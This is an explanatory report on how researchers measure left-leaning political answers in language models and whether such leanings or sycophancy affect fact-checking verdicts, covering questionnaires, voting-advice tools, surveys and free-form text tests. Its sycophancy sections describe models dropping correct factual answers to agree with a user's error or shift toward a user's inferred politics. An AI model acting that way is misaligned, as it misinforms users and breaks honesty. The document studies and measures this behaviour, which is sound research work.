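# Left-leaning preferences and sycophancy in language models, and whether they affect fact-checking

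## What political leaning, sycophancy and truth judgements mean

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these chatbots political questions and use them to check political claims. Many studies report that the models give left-leaning answers to questions of political opinion. Far fewer studies have examined whether that tendency also changes what the models judge to be true.

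Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether taxes on the rich should rise, and the chatbot says they should. The user then asks whether it is correct that the richest 1 per cent of taxpayers pay 40 per cent of the country's income tax. The first answer is an opinion, because it depends on how much a person cares about equality, growth or keeping what one has earned. The second is a verdict, or truth judgement, which can be checked against tax records.

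A chatbot can express opinions that favor one political side without favoring that side when it judges whether claims are true. Similarly, economists who want higher taxes and economists who want lower taxes can both read a tax table correctly. A chatbot might also decline every opinion question and still mark one side's claims false too often.

Researchers' tests sometimes mix opinions with truth judgements. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz that researchers often give to models, includes the statement "Astrology accurately explains many things", which is a claim about the world. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) regard that item as irrelevant to politics. Yet they put political statements to models in ten ways, two of which ask the model to decide whether the statement is truthful. An answer is a truth judgement only if facts could show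 it to be wrong, even when the prompt uses the word "true".

### Models and the task of fact-checking

Developers train a model in stages, and researchers often compare models from different stages. A base model has only been trained to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. Given a question, it may well continue with another question instead of answering. Developers then train it on examples of requests with good replies (instruction tuning). This is usually followed by preference tuning, in which human or AI raters compare candidate answers. In the standard method, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters prefer, and use its score as the reward in further training of the first model.

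That score can also reflect things raters like besides accuracy, such as agreement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes a long line of work that traces sycophancy to this stage, where raters favour answers that affirm the user, so training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

In most fact-checking experiments, a language model receives a claim, sometimes with evidence such as a news article or search results. It then labels the claim "true" or "false", or grades it on a longer scale with values like "half true". Without evidence, the model can rely only on what it learned in training. Human fact-checkers also choose which claims to check and explain their reasoning, and a political leaning could affect those steps too.

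Here, a model's verdict means only the label it outputs. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) notes that the nature of truth is philosophically complicated, and that it remains open whether models represent truth internally. Researchers can study fact-checking without settling these questions, because they can compare the label with the factual record.

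### Left and right

Most researchers write about "political bias". Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object to the phrase because a bias in statistics is a distance from the true value, and nobody has defined a neutral point in politics to measure from. They instead study ideology as a pattern of expressed positions, much as political scientists place legislators by their votes, and make no claim about beliefs. In their view, a model doesn't have a single ideology but a family of answer patterns that vary with the role, instructions and wording in the prompt. A political leaning is therefore a tendency to give answers closer to one political side than to another on a particular test, under stated conditions.

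Studies fix the two sides in different ways. Faulborn and colleagues take statements from an international values survey and from the Political Compass Test. Two of the researchers labelled by hand whether agreement with each statement is left or right, and whether the statement concerns economic or cultural matters. For each side they then compute

net agreement = (A − D) / (A + D + N)

where A, D and N count the answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. The overall score is net agreement with right-wing statements minus net agreement with left-wing ones, divided by two, so that it runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model has a net agreement of 0.4 with left-wing statements and −0.2 with right-wing ones, it scores −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, which is sensible, since its answers favour neither side.

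Other studies define the sides by party. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool that measures how closely a person's answers match each party's positions. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) compares party families across 37 languages, for example social democrats with nationalists and the far right. It measures how well a model predicts each family's texts, without asking the model questions. Aldahoul and colleagues compare models with American legislators, judges and voters.

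These definitions differ between countries. "Liberal" means left in the United States, while Germany's liberal party, the FDP, wants lower taxes and lighter regulation. Support for compulsory health insurance sounds left-wing in an American survey, but German Christian Democrats support it too. Results based on the Wahl-O-Mat and on votes in the US Congress may therefore both be labeled "left-leaning" but describe rather different positions.

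### What goes into a verdict

It helps to write a verdict as a function of everything that could affect it:

V = M(F, W, S, A, E)

M is the model, with whatever leaning it has. F is the factual content of the claim, here that the richest 1 per cent pay 40 per cent of income tax, and W is the wording. S is the speaker whom the prompt names as the claim's source. A is the asker, the person who the model is told, or infers, is asking the question. E is any evidence in the prompt.

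Wording can give a claim a political slant without changing the fact it states. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists several devices. A euphemism describes a harsh reality in soft language, and a dysphemism describes an opponent's actions in harsh language. Verbs of attribution can also carry a slant, as when one politician "noted" the tax figure and another "alleged" it. Two versions of a claim that state the same fact but differ in one such feature are called a minimal pair. Comparing a model's verdicts on the two versions isolates the effect of that feature.

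To a first approximation, only F and E should affect the verdict. But a speaker's long record of false statements gives some reason for doubt when the model has no other evidence, and substituting a word sometimes changes what the claim asserts. If the verdict shifts when the speaker (S) or the wording (W) changes, that is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't yet prove a fault.

In this report, carry-over means that a model's political leaning affects its verdicts on factual claims. Researchers can test for it by training or instructing the same model to lean left and then right, giving both versions the same claims, and comparing the labels. They can also keep the model the same and change a claim's wording or speaker so that it seems left-wing or right-wing. If carry-over occurs, a left-leaning model should mark the left-wing version true more often. This result would be weaker evidence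 than a difference in the first test, because loaded words might lower a verdict whatever their politics. The first test is also limited, since a leaning that an experimenter has put into a model may not behave like one that comes from ordinary training.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a shift in an answer towards what the user believes or seems to want, without new evidence. In the notation above, A changes and the verdict moves towards it, while F and E stay the same. Researchers also use the word more broadly. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers that apply it to anything from endorsing a false claim to flattering the user's intelligence. They distinguish between yielding on a verifiable position, where the model gives up a correct factual answer in favour of the user's error, and yielding on a subjective one, where it adopts the user's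 opinion or moral stance. This matches the distinction between verdict and opinion. Like Aldahoul and colleagues on ideology, they describe a pattern in outputs and don't assume intent.

Definitions part ways over whether a user's belief counts as evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) sets the strictest standard. Its first condition, pressure independence, requires the model's distribution of answers π to stay exactly the same whether or not the prompt contains an assertion of authority P:

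π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q)

with Q the question and C the supplied context. Its other condition, evidence responsiveness, requires the distribution to change when a context that supports the opposite answer replaces C. Both are necessary, because a model that answers "false" to everything would pass the pressure test.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, take a more permissive view. They accept some movement towards another person's opinion, because a rational listener treats that opinion as evidence. They ask a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the user's own. Suppose the answers are 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The rise from 60 to 70 may be ordinary updating on someone's opinion, but the rise from 70 to 80 is harder to justify, since only the identity of the person holding the opinion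 has changed. However, Atwell and colleagues expect a third party's view to hint at the user's, so the 70 per cent may already include some sycophancy.

On most questions of fact, the gap between these standards is small. A user who says only "I'm sure that figure is wrong" has added very little evidence, while one who pastes in the tax authority's table has changed E, so a new verdict is reasonable. Shapira and colleagues judge the change by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. These can differ, since an unsupported assertion can happen to be true and good evidence can point to the wrong answer. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) say sycophancy requires a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a loss of what they call epistemic integrity, meaning grounding in evidence and a willingness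 to correct. They concede that factual accuracy is a more objective criterion, and it is often easier to apply to verdicts, where a correct answer exists.

Counting cases takes some care. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, defines two rates for a model that gives a first verdict v₁, hears the user object, and gives a second verdict v₂, where y is the correct answer:

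capitulation rate = share of trials with v₂ ≠ v₁

sycophantic capitulation rate = share of trials with v₁ = y and v₂ ≠ y

Suppose a model changes 30 of its 100 verdicts after a user objects, 20 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. Its overall flip rate is 30 per cent, and its rate of right-to-wrong changes is 20 per cent. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, warn that a single flip rate counts both corrections and capitulations. They add a control that replays the same conversation without the user's objection. If 8 verdicts change in the replay anyway, the objection accounts for 22 of the 30 points. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) restricts the count further, to questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors caused by ignorance are not counted as deference.

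Sycophancy has no fixed political direction, because a sycophantic model errs toward the politics of whoever is asking. A test that averages over left-wing and right-wing users could score the model as balanced even though it misinforms both groups.

### Truth-bias

Truth-bias is a tendency to judge statements true whether or not they are. The term comes from research on how people detect lies, where truth-default theory holds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn’t Enough*, measure it in models as

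truth-bias = messages judged truthful / all messages judged

and count anything above 50 per cent as a bias. That threshold makes sense only if half the messages are truthful, as in their test set of genuine and fabricated hotel reviews. On a set in which 80 per cent of the claims are true, a perfect judge would score 80.

Jittham describes sycophancy as related to truth-bias but distinct from it. Sycophancy is a shift towards the user's view, whereas truth-bias can occur even when the user has no view. If a user presents a false claim as their own belief and the model calls it true, either could be the cause. If the user doubts the claim instead, the two can be distinguished, because a truth-biased model still tends to answer "true" while a sycophantic one switches to "false". Barkett and colleagues interpret high accuracy on truthful reviews combined with low accuracy on deceptive ones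 as a sign of sycophancy. But none of their three prompts includes the user's opinion, so this pattern is evidence of truth-bias and doesn't show whether the models are sycophantic.

### From a questionnaire to a misjudged fact

If a model answers a questionnaire like a left-wing voter, it does not follow that it misjudges facts in favour of the left. That inference has at least five steps, and each needs its own evidence.

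1. The questionnaire score has to reflect the model more than the questionnaire. Faulborn and colleagues point out that the Political Compass Test has little documentation and contains loaded statements that steer the response. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) checks for this kind of dependence by running the test in 300 configurations that vary, among other things, the language, the instructions and the order of the options.

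2. The leaning has to appear in ordinary use. Many tests force a choice between fixed options, while users write freely and get paragraphs back. Many also use a default prompt, which gives no information about the asker, and real conversations often give a good deal.

3. The leaning has to carry over from opinions to verdicts. Evidence here is thin: Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025), in *PolBiX*, still called the effects on tasks like fact-checking underexplored. A test has to vary the leaning, or the political colour of the claim, while the facts stay fixed.

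4. The affected verdicts have to be wrong, and wrong in one direction. If more of the false claims in a test set come from right-wing speakers, an accurate model will mark more right-wing claims false. The useful comparison is between error rates: how often the model rejects true claims from each side, and how often it accepts false ones. This in turn depends on trustworthy labels, which usually come from human fact-checkers, and their selection of claims may have a slant of its own.

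5. The errors have to persist in the systems people use. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers has evidence in front of it that a bare model in an experiment lacks, and that evidence may override a leaning or bring in a new one. Effects on readers are a further step again. Aldahoul and colleagues caution that the views a model expresses and the influence it has on its users need not move together.

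## Questionnaire tests of political leaning

Researchers usually measure a model's political leaning by giving it a questionnaire written for people and scoring its answers as they would a person's. The result depends partly on what they compare the answers with. The Political Compass Test uses a fixed scale, while other tests use party programmes, the opinions of voters or votes in parliament.

### The Political Compass Test

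The test has 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. It produces two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic views (left to right) and one for social views (libertarian to authoritarian).

The test's owners don't publish its weights, but anyone can submit answers to the website and see the score. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reconstructs the weights from the scores of 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen statements affect only the economic coordinate, 43 affect only the social one, and one affects neither. Changing a single answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, or the social one by 0.47.

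Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a scoring formula from earlier work:

economic coordinate = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social coordinate = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

Each answer adds its own weight to the sum. If the economic weights of a model's answers add up to −40, its economic coordinate is −4.62.

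A coordinate of −4.62 means that the model tends to pick the answers that the test's designers counted as left-wing. It doesn't measure how far the model is from today's voters, because zero on this scale is not the average position of any electorate. The test's statements have also hardly changed since it was created in 2001, while the issues that divide voters have.

### Voting-advice tools

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new Wahl-O-Mat before each major election. The version for the 2025 federal election listed 38 statements and every party's official position on each. Users answer yes, neutral or no. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes the scoring for each statement as two points if the user and the party hold the same position, one if exactly one of them is neutral, and none if they are opposed. A hypothetical model that agrees with a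 party on 20 statements, differs on 10 where one of the two is neutral, and opposes it on 8 would get 50 of a possible 76 points, a match of 66 per cent.

This gives one percentage per party. Exler and colleagues turn the percentages into a single score by imagining a parliament in which each party's seats are proportional to its match with the model:

θ = Σ pᵢnᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of seats of party i, and pᵢ is its place in the seating order of the Bundestag: −1 for the Left Party, −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the AfD. Suppose a model matches these parties at 70, 65, 70, 50 and 35 per cent respectively (again invented figures). Then θ is −42.5/290, or about 15 per cent to the left.

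The seating order is a crude scale. It puts the Greens in the middle, so a model that gave all its seats to the Greens would count as perfectly centrist. The score is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how left-wing any of them is.

### Opinion surveys with known party answers

Opinion surveys offer a better reference point, because they record how real people answered. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used US opinion polls to build OpinionQA, a dataset that compares models with 60 demographic groups. To compare two sets of answers, researchers in this line of work use the Wasserstein distance. It measures how far one would have to move answers along the ordered options to turn one group's distribution into the other's. With K options,

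WD = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₍K₋₁₎ − G₍K₋₁₎|

normalised WD = WD / (K − 1)

where Fₖ is the share of the first group that chose option k or an earlier one, and Gₖ is the same share for the second group. The normalised distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when everyone in one group picks the first option and everyone in the other picks the last.

In a made-up example, a question has four options. Democrats choose them in the proportions (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), Republicans choose them in the proportions (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), and the model always picks the first option.

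| | Up to option 1 | Up to option 2 | Up to option 3 | Sum of gaps from model | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – |
| Democrats | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.27 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.0 | 0.67 |

The model is closer to the Democrats, at a distance of 0.27, than to the Republicans. If it always picked the second option, its distance from the Democrats would be the same, but its distance from the Republicans would fall to 0.40, so describing its position requires both distances.

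Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) apply this measure to 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which records the party each respondent leans towards, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. They count the share of questions on which a model is closer to Democrats than to Republicans. A narrow margin counts as much as a wide one in this share, so they also report it for just the questions on which the parties differ most.

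### Votes in parliament

Questionnaires contain a few dozen hand-picked statements. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead collected every motion they could from a given period, which gave them 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the preambles, which often argue for the motion, and asked each model to vote for or against the proposed action. Models could also abstain on the Spanish motions, as members of the Spanish parliament can. The researchers compared the models' votes with those of 15 Dutch, 9 Norwegian and 10 Spanish parties.

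Chen and colleagues also placed models and parties on the same two scales, taken from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. In that survey, political scientists rate European parties from 0 to 10 on economic policy and on a cultural scale that runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes.

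The method avoids hand-picked statements, but raw agreement with a party can mislead because some parties vote for most motions and others vote against most. A model that approved nearly everything would agree most with the parties that approve most, whatever their politics.

### Early findings

The first studies tested models that are now several generations old. Hartmann and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT soon after its release. Lerner and Yvon report that its answers to German and Dutch voting-advice tools matched the programmes of socialist and green parties. Santurkar and colleagues found a left lean in some models tuned with human feedback, and found that models poorly reflected the opinions of some groups, including widowed people and those over 65.

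Motoki and colleagues (2023) placed ChatGPT on the libertarian left of the Political Compass. They extended the study to Brazil and the United Kingdom by asking the model to answer as a voter from those countries, but Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the prompts were all in English. Rozado (2024) gave political orientation tests to a wider range of chatbots and again found a preference for positions left of centre.

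### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies cover more models and more countries. In Germany, Exler and colleagues tested seven open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The answers of all seven matched left-wing parties better than right-wing ones. The average θ was 13.5 per cent to the left with the German statements and 15.0 per cent with an English translation. DeepSeek R1 had the median score, so there was no sign that a model's country of origin mattered much, although one Chinese model is weak evidence.

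Faulborn and colleagues gave 89 statements to 11 models in 30 prompt versions, three times each, and collected 88,110 responses. No model was clearly on the right. The instruction-tuned models leaned left, while the base models were close to the centre, which may help explain where the lean comes from. The size of the lean varied widely, with GPT-3.5 well to the left and GPT-4 close to the centre. Even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway from the centre to the left edge of the scale.

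In the parliamentary tests, models voted most often with left-wing and green parties and least often with the far right. The Dutch models agreed most with parties such as the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals, and least with the PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Spain, models agreed very little with the conservative People's Party and even less with Vox.

The models look more moderate on the map. On the Dutch data, they score about 4 to 6 on the economic scale and 5 to 6 on the cultural one, while the progressive Dutch parties have cultural scores of 1 to 2. Chen and colleagues describe the models' cultural values as liberal and progressive, but these Dutch scores are in the middle of the scale. This may be because weaker models vote inconsistently, which would pull them towards the middle of a map made by regression. Most of the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters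 (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-4o mini, so the findings may not apply to current systems.

In February and March 2026, Danish researchers led by Stephanie Brandl gave language models candidate tests, which match Danish voters with politicians. They tested models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, along with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models. *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release on the study, reports that every model was at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. The press release gives no scores.

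The same researchers also asked chatbots to recommend a party to fictitious voters, whose views they took from real candidates' answers. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often. Some models never ranked Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats first. A left–right score would show little of this skew between parties.

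For the United States, Törnberg and Schimmel tested six models in April 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Each was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57 to 63 per cent of the Pew questions. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, the figure rose to 75–82 per cent. All six also leaned left on the Political Compass and on Pew's Political Typology quiz. These results are for a default prompt and change considerably when the asker claims to be a conservative.

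In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of tests. They gave 26 models the Political Compass and two other online tests, SapplyValues and 8 Values, ten times each. Unlike the Compass, the other two have separate axes for state authority and cultural values. The table shows how many models had average scores on each side of the midpoint.

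| Models out of 26 that are | Political Compass | SapplyValues | 8 Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically left | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Libertarian rather than authoritarian | 25 | 5 | 23 |
| Culturally progressive | no separate axis | 26 | 26 |

The economic and cultural leans appear on every test that measures them. The exception on economics is xAI's Grok 4, which is barely left of centre on the Compass (−0.44) and right of centre on the other two tests.

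The label "libertarian" is much less well supported. On SapplyValues, 21 of the 26 models score as authoritarian. Across models, the Compass's social coordinate has almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority score (r = 0.05), but a fairly strong one with its progressive score (r = −0.64). Models seem to score as libertarian on the Compass largely because they give culturally progressive answers. Reports that models are on the "libertarian left" are therefore better evidence of progressive views on social issues than of opposition to state power.

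### Does the forced choice create the lean?

Most of these tests make the model choose from a fixed list of answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models can answer differently when they are free to respond in their own words, and that small changes to the instructions also alter the result. If forcing a choice produced the left lean, the questionnaire results would be weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

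Forced-choice questions introduce errors because some models favour the first option, or a particular letter, regardless of the statement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* corrects for this by reversing the order of the answers and the order of their letters, then averaging over all four combinations. A model that always picks the first option then scores zero, so habits of this kind can't produce a political lean.

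Faulborn and colleagues let the models write freely under nine of their ten instructions, then used a trained classifier to label each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. They discarded about a third of the data because the classifier wasn't confident enough. The tenth instruction, which required a rating from 1 to 5, shifted the scores much more than the others did, but not in a consistent direction. But the tuned models also leaned left when they wrote freely.

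*Navigating the digital spectrum* compares the two formats more directly. In an English-only test, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models first wrote an answer and then chose the option that fitted it. Where the written answer ended in an explicit position, the choice agreed with it 95 per cent of the time. On average, the models scored 0.65 points further left economically and 0.72 points more libertarian than when they chose an option straight away. With written reasoning switched on, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points.

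Only 12 prompts per model were the same in both formats, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, they are in the opposite direction from what the objection predicts. The format changes a model's coordinates, but models lean left even without a forced choice.

### Wording and language

A model's response to a single statement can be a misleading guide to its politics. In an example from Faulborn and colleagues, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, a right-wing position on the Political Compass. It also agreed that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, a left-wing position in the World Values Survey. Both statements are easy to agree with, and a test that included only one of them would get the model's view of welfare wrong. Faulborn and colleagues therefore also gave the models a reversed version of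 every statement.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. One untuned Llama 2 model came out moderately left when the prompt said "Give your opinion on the provided statement", and strongly right when it said "Please respond to the provided statement". The tuned models, apart from GPT-3.5, varied less with the wording. The rankings of the 11 models on the Political Compass and the World Values Survey were similar but not identical, with rank correlations of 0.60 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones (1 would be perfect agreement). GPT-3.5 looked more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey.

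*Navigating the digital spectrum* tested eight models in 14 languages and found that changing the language typically shifted the results by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. Languages with little training text, such as Slovenian, didn't shift the results more than French or German did.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found some larger effects when they gave the Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's economic coordinate was −5.65 in English and −0.87 in French. GPT-5.2's moved the other way, from −5.71 in English to −7.43 in French. No language shifted all the models' scores in the same direction.

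They then checked whether the questionnaire itself caused the differences between languages. A new machine translation gave much the same differences, so the official translations weren't the cause. Rewording the statements had more effect. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right in Spanish than in English, and rewording removed this gap. In English, rewording alone moved four of the five models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on the economic axis. All had started below −4.8, so they remained on the left.

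With the official questionnaires, all five models scored on the economic left in all three languages, but their order was much less stable. Depending on the axis and language, four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped places when the test was given in Spanish or French instead of English. Some of these models had nearly equal scores in English, so a swap does not necessarily mean much. Still, a ranking of chatbots from most to least left-wing is not reliable if it is based on one questionnaire in one language.

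Other tests don't always show such large differences between languages. Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, gave models 239 statements from voting-advice tools in five Western European languages and found that the models' answers hardly changed from one language to another. That study kept only the six of 15 models that had passed a check for consistent answers, so part of the language effect in other studies may come from models that answer inconsistently in any language.

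### The surplus of right-wing statements

The Political Compass isn't balanced. Törnberg and Schimmel coded its statements by hand and found 36 that a right-wing person would agree with, 20 that a left-wing person would agree with, and 6 without political content. Many people who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of the content, and models may do the same. Törnberg and Schimmel score "agree" as 1 point in the statement's direction, so a model that answered "agree" throughout would average

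(36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26

on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Their six models scored between −1.23 and −0.42. An agreeable model should look more right-wing on this test than it otherwise would, so agreeableness can't explain the left lean.

However, a tendency to disagree could explain a left-leaning result. Many of the statements are blunt, and a cautious chatbot might reject them for their tone. A model that disagreed with every statement would score as left-leaning on Törnberg and Schimmel's scale.

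Whether this imbalance is a serious problem depends on the axis. Nearly all of it is in the social statements, of which they code 25 as right-wing and 10 as left-wing, compared with 11 and 10 of the economic ones. The weights in *Navigating the digital spectrum* are similar. Agreement counts as left on nine economic statements and as right on the other nine, while the social statements split 31 to 12. A model that always disagreed would therefore get an economic coordinate of about zero, so a habit of agreeing or disagreeing can't explain the economic lean.

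The habit of disagreeing matters more on the social axis. *Navigating the digital spectrum* calculates that answering "strongly disagree" throughout shifts the social coordinate by 4.36 points. It reports the shift as authoritarian, but this looks like a sign error. When a prompt told the models to accept each statement's premise, they agreed more with several authoritarian statements, and every model moved towards the authoritarian end.

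The same work provides a fairer measure. It splits the statements into those where agreement counts as libertarian and those where it counts as authoritarian, finds the share of each group on which the model's most likely answer is on the libertarian side, and averages the two shares. A model that always agrees, always disagrees or answers at random gets 0.50. The largest Gemma 3 model scored 0.70 and the largest Qwen 3 model 0.69. The lean on social questions is therefore also real, although the test's label for it is doubtful.

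### Are larger models further left?

Exler and colleagues conclude that political bias increases with a model's size. The models they tested with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average θ of 9 per cent to the left, those with 32 billion had 14 per cent, and those with 70 billion had 22 per cent. The sample is small, and both of the largest models were versions of Llama. Faulborn and colleagues found little difference between smaller and larger tuned models in the Llama 2 and Falcon families, which ranged from 7 to 40 billion parameters.

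The Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 results suggest a possible explanation. The table gives the share of economic statements on which a model's most likely answer was left-leaning. Random answers would produce 0.50.

| Gemma 3 | Share | Qwen 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.50 | 4 billion | 0.55 |
| 4 billion | 0.56 | 8 billion | 0.59 |
| 12 billion | 0.61 | 14 billion | 0.65 |
| 27 billion | 0.71 | 32 billion | 0.67 |

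The smallest Gemma model is close to the centre of the Compass because its answers have no consistent political direction, not because they are moderate. The same could have happened with the Wahl-O-Mat, since a model that answered at random would match all five parties about equally well and have a θ close to zero. Larger models may look further left partly because they respond more consistently to what the statements mean.

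If so, the effect should level off once models are good enough to answer consistently. The scores that Sakhawat and colleagues report fit this fairly well. On the Compass's economic axis, GPT-4.1 nano scored −4.2, while the larger GPT-4.1 mini and the full GPT-4.1 both scored −5.0. GPT-5 nano scored −3.4, GPT-5 mini −5.9 and the full GPT-5 −5.4. Llama 3 scored −3.7 with 8 billion parameters and −3.8 with 70 billion. Very small models tend to lean left less strongly, but among more capable models there is little evidence that larger ones lean further left.

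## Political slant in free-form answers

People often ask chatbots to explain a policy, draft a speech or help with an essay. A political questionnaire can't show which arguments a model includes in such a text, which it leaves out, or whether it writes as willingly for one side as for the other. A score near the middle can also hide opposite leans on different issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks neutral on a left–right scale but writes pro-environmental text about climate and tough-on-crime text about gangs.

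### Scoring a text

Researchers can ask people to read the texts and say which way they lean. This doesn't require a definition of slant, but it is expensive, and readers' own politics affect their judgments. Most large tests instead use a judge model, a second language model that reads each text and labels it following written instructions. Researchers can then compare a label such as "in favour of a wealth tax" with the positions of parties or voters, without asking anyone what counts as left.

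Judge models are fairly good at recognising a stance. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 500 texts that two people had labelled by hand. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 score of 0.77 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). It almost never mistook a text in favour of something for a text against it.

Judging whether a text is left-wing or right-wing seems harder. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) gave three judge models a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. On a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), the average scores were +50, −62 and +15.5, so the judges placed the balanced answer somewhat to the left.

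In the main test, Khetan and Khetan had eight models act out 20 scenarios, such as a union drive at work, in which pressure to take a side grew over four stages. Seven models scored between +25 and +39. Grok scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero. Subtracting the 15.5-point offset roughly halves the seven models' scores but leaves them on the left. One balanced answer is weak evidence for a correction, though other research also supports one. When Sakhawat and colleagues had models classify news articles, the models often labelled neutral articles left-leaning. They recognised 19.2 per cent of far-left articles and only 2.0 per cent of far-right ones. Models that judged chatbot answers in the same way would rate a balanced chatbot as left-wing.

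### What American readers perceived

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The raters compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 evaluations in total, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

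On 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The perceived slant is harder to attribute to Republicans' own distance from the centre because Democrats saw it too.

Readers perceived the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's. They perceived the second-strongest in models from Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased. On average, readers' ratings of Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

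Omissions seem to have made readers more likely to rate an answer as slanted. Readers rated an answer about the death penalty from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba as left-leaning. The answer favored abolition because an execution allows no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told the models to take a neutral stance. Readers found the new answers less biased, better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use the models. The perceived slant fell most among Republicans. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance", so part of the effect may come from vocabulary. But at least some content changed too, since a Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty set out strong arguments from both sides.

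Readers' ratings don't measure whether an answer is accurate. Accuracy matters less for most of the questions because they are about values, but Hall told Harrison that users may see a factually incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. He also said that AI models can't yet predict users' perceptions accurately, which is a reason not to substitute a judge model for readers.

### IssueBench

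Röttger and colleagues wanted prompts that resemble what people type. They began with 1.77 million prompts from five collections of users' conversations with chatbots and removed those unrelated to politics. From the rest they took 212 issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", keeping the users' spelling mistakes. They worded each issue neutrally ("capitalism"), positively ("capitalism being good") and negatively ("capitalism being bad"). Combining each request with all three wordings of each issue gives about 2.49 million prompts.

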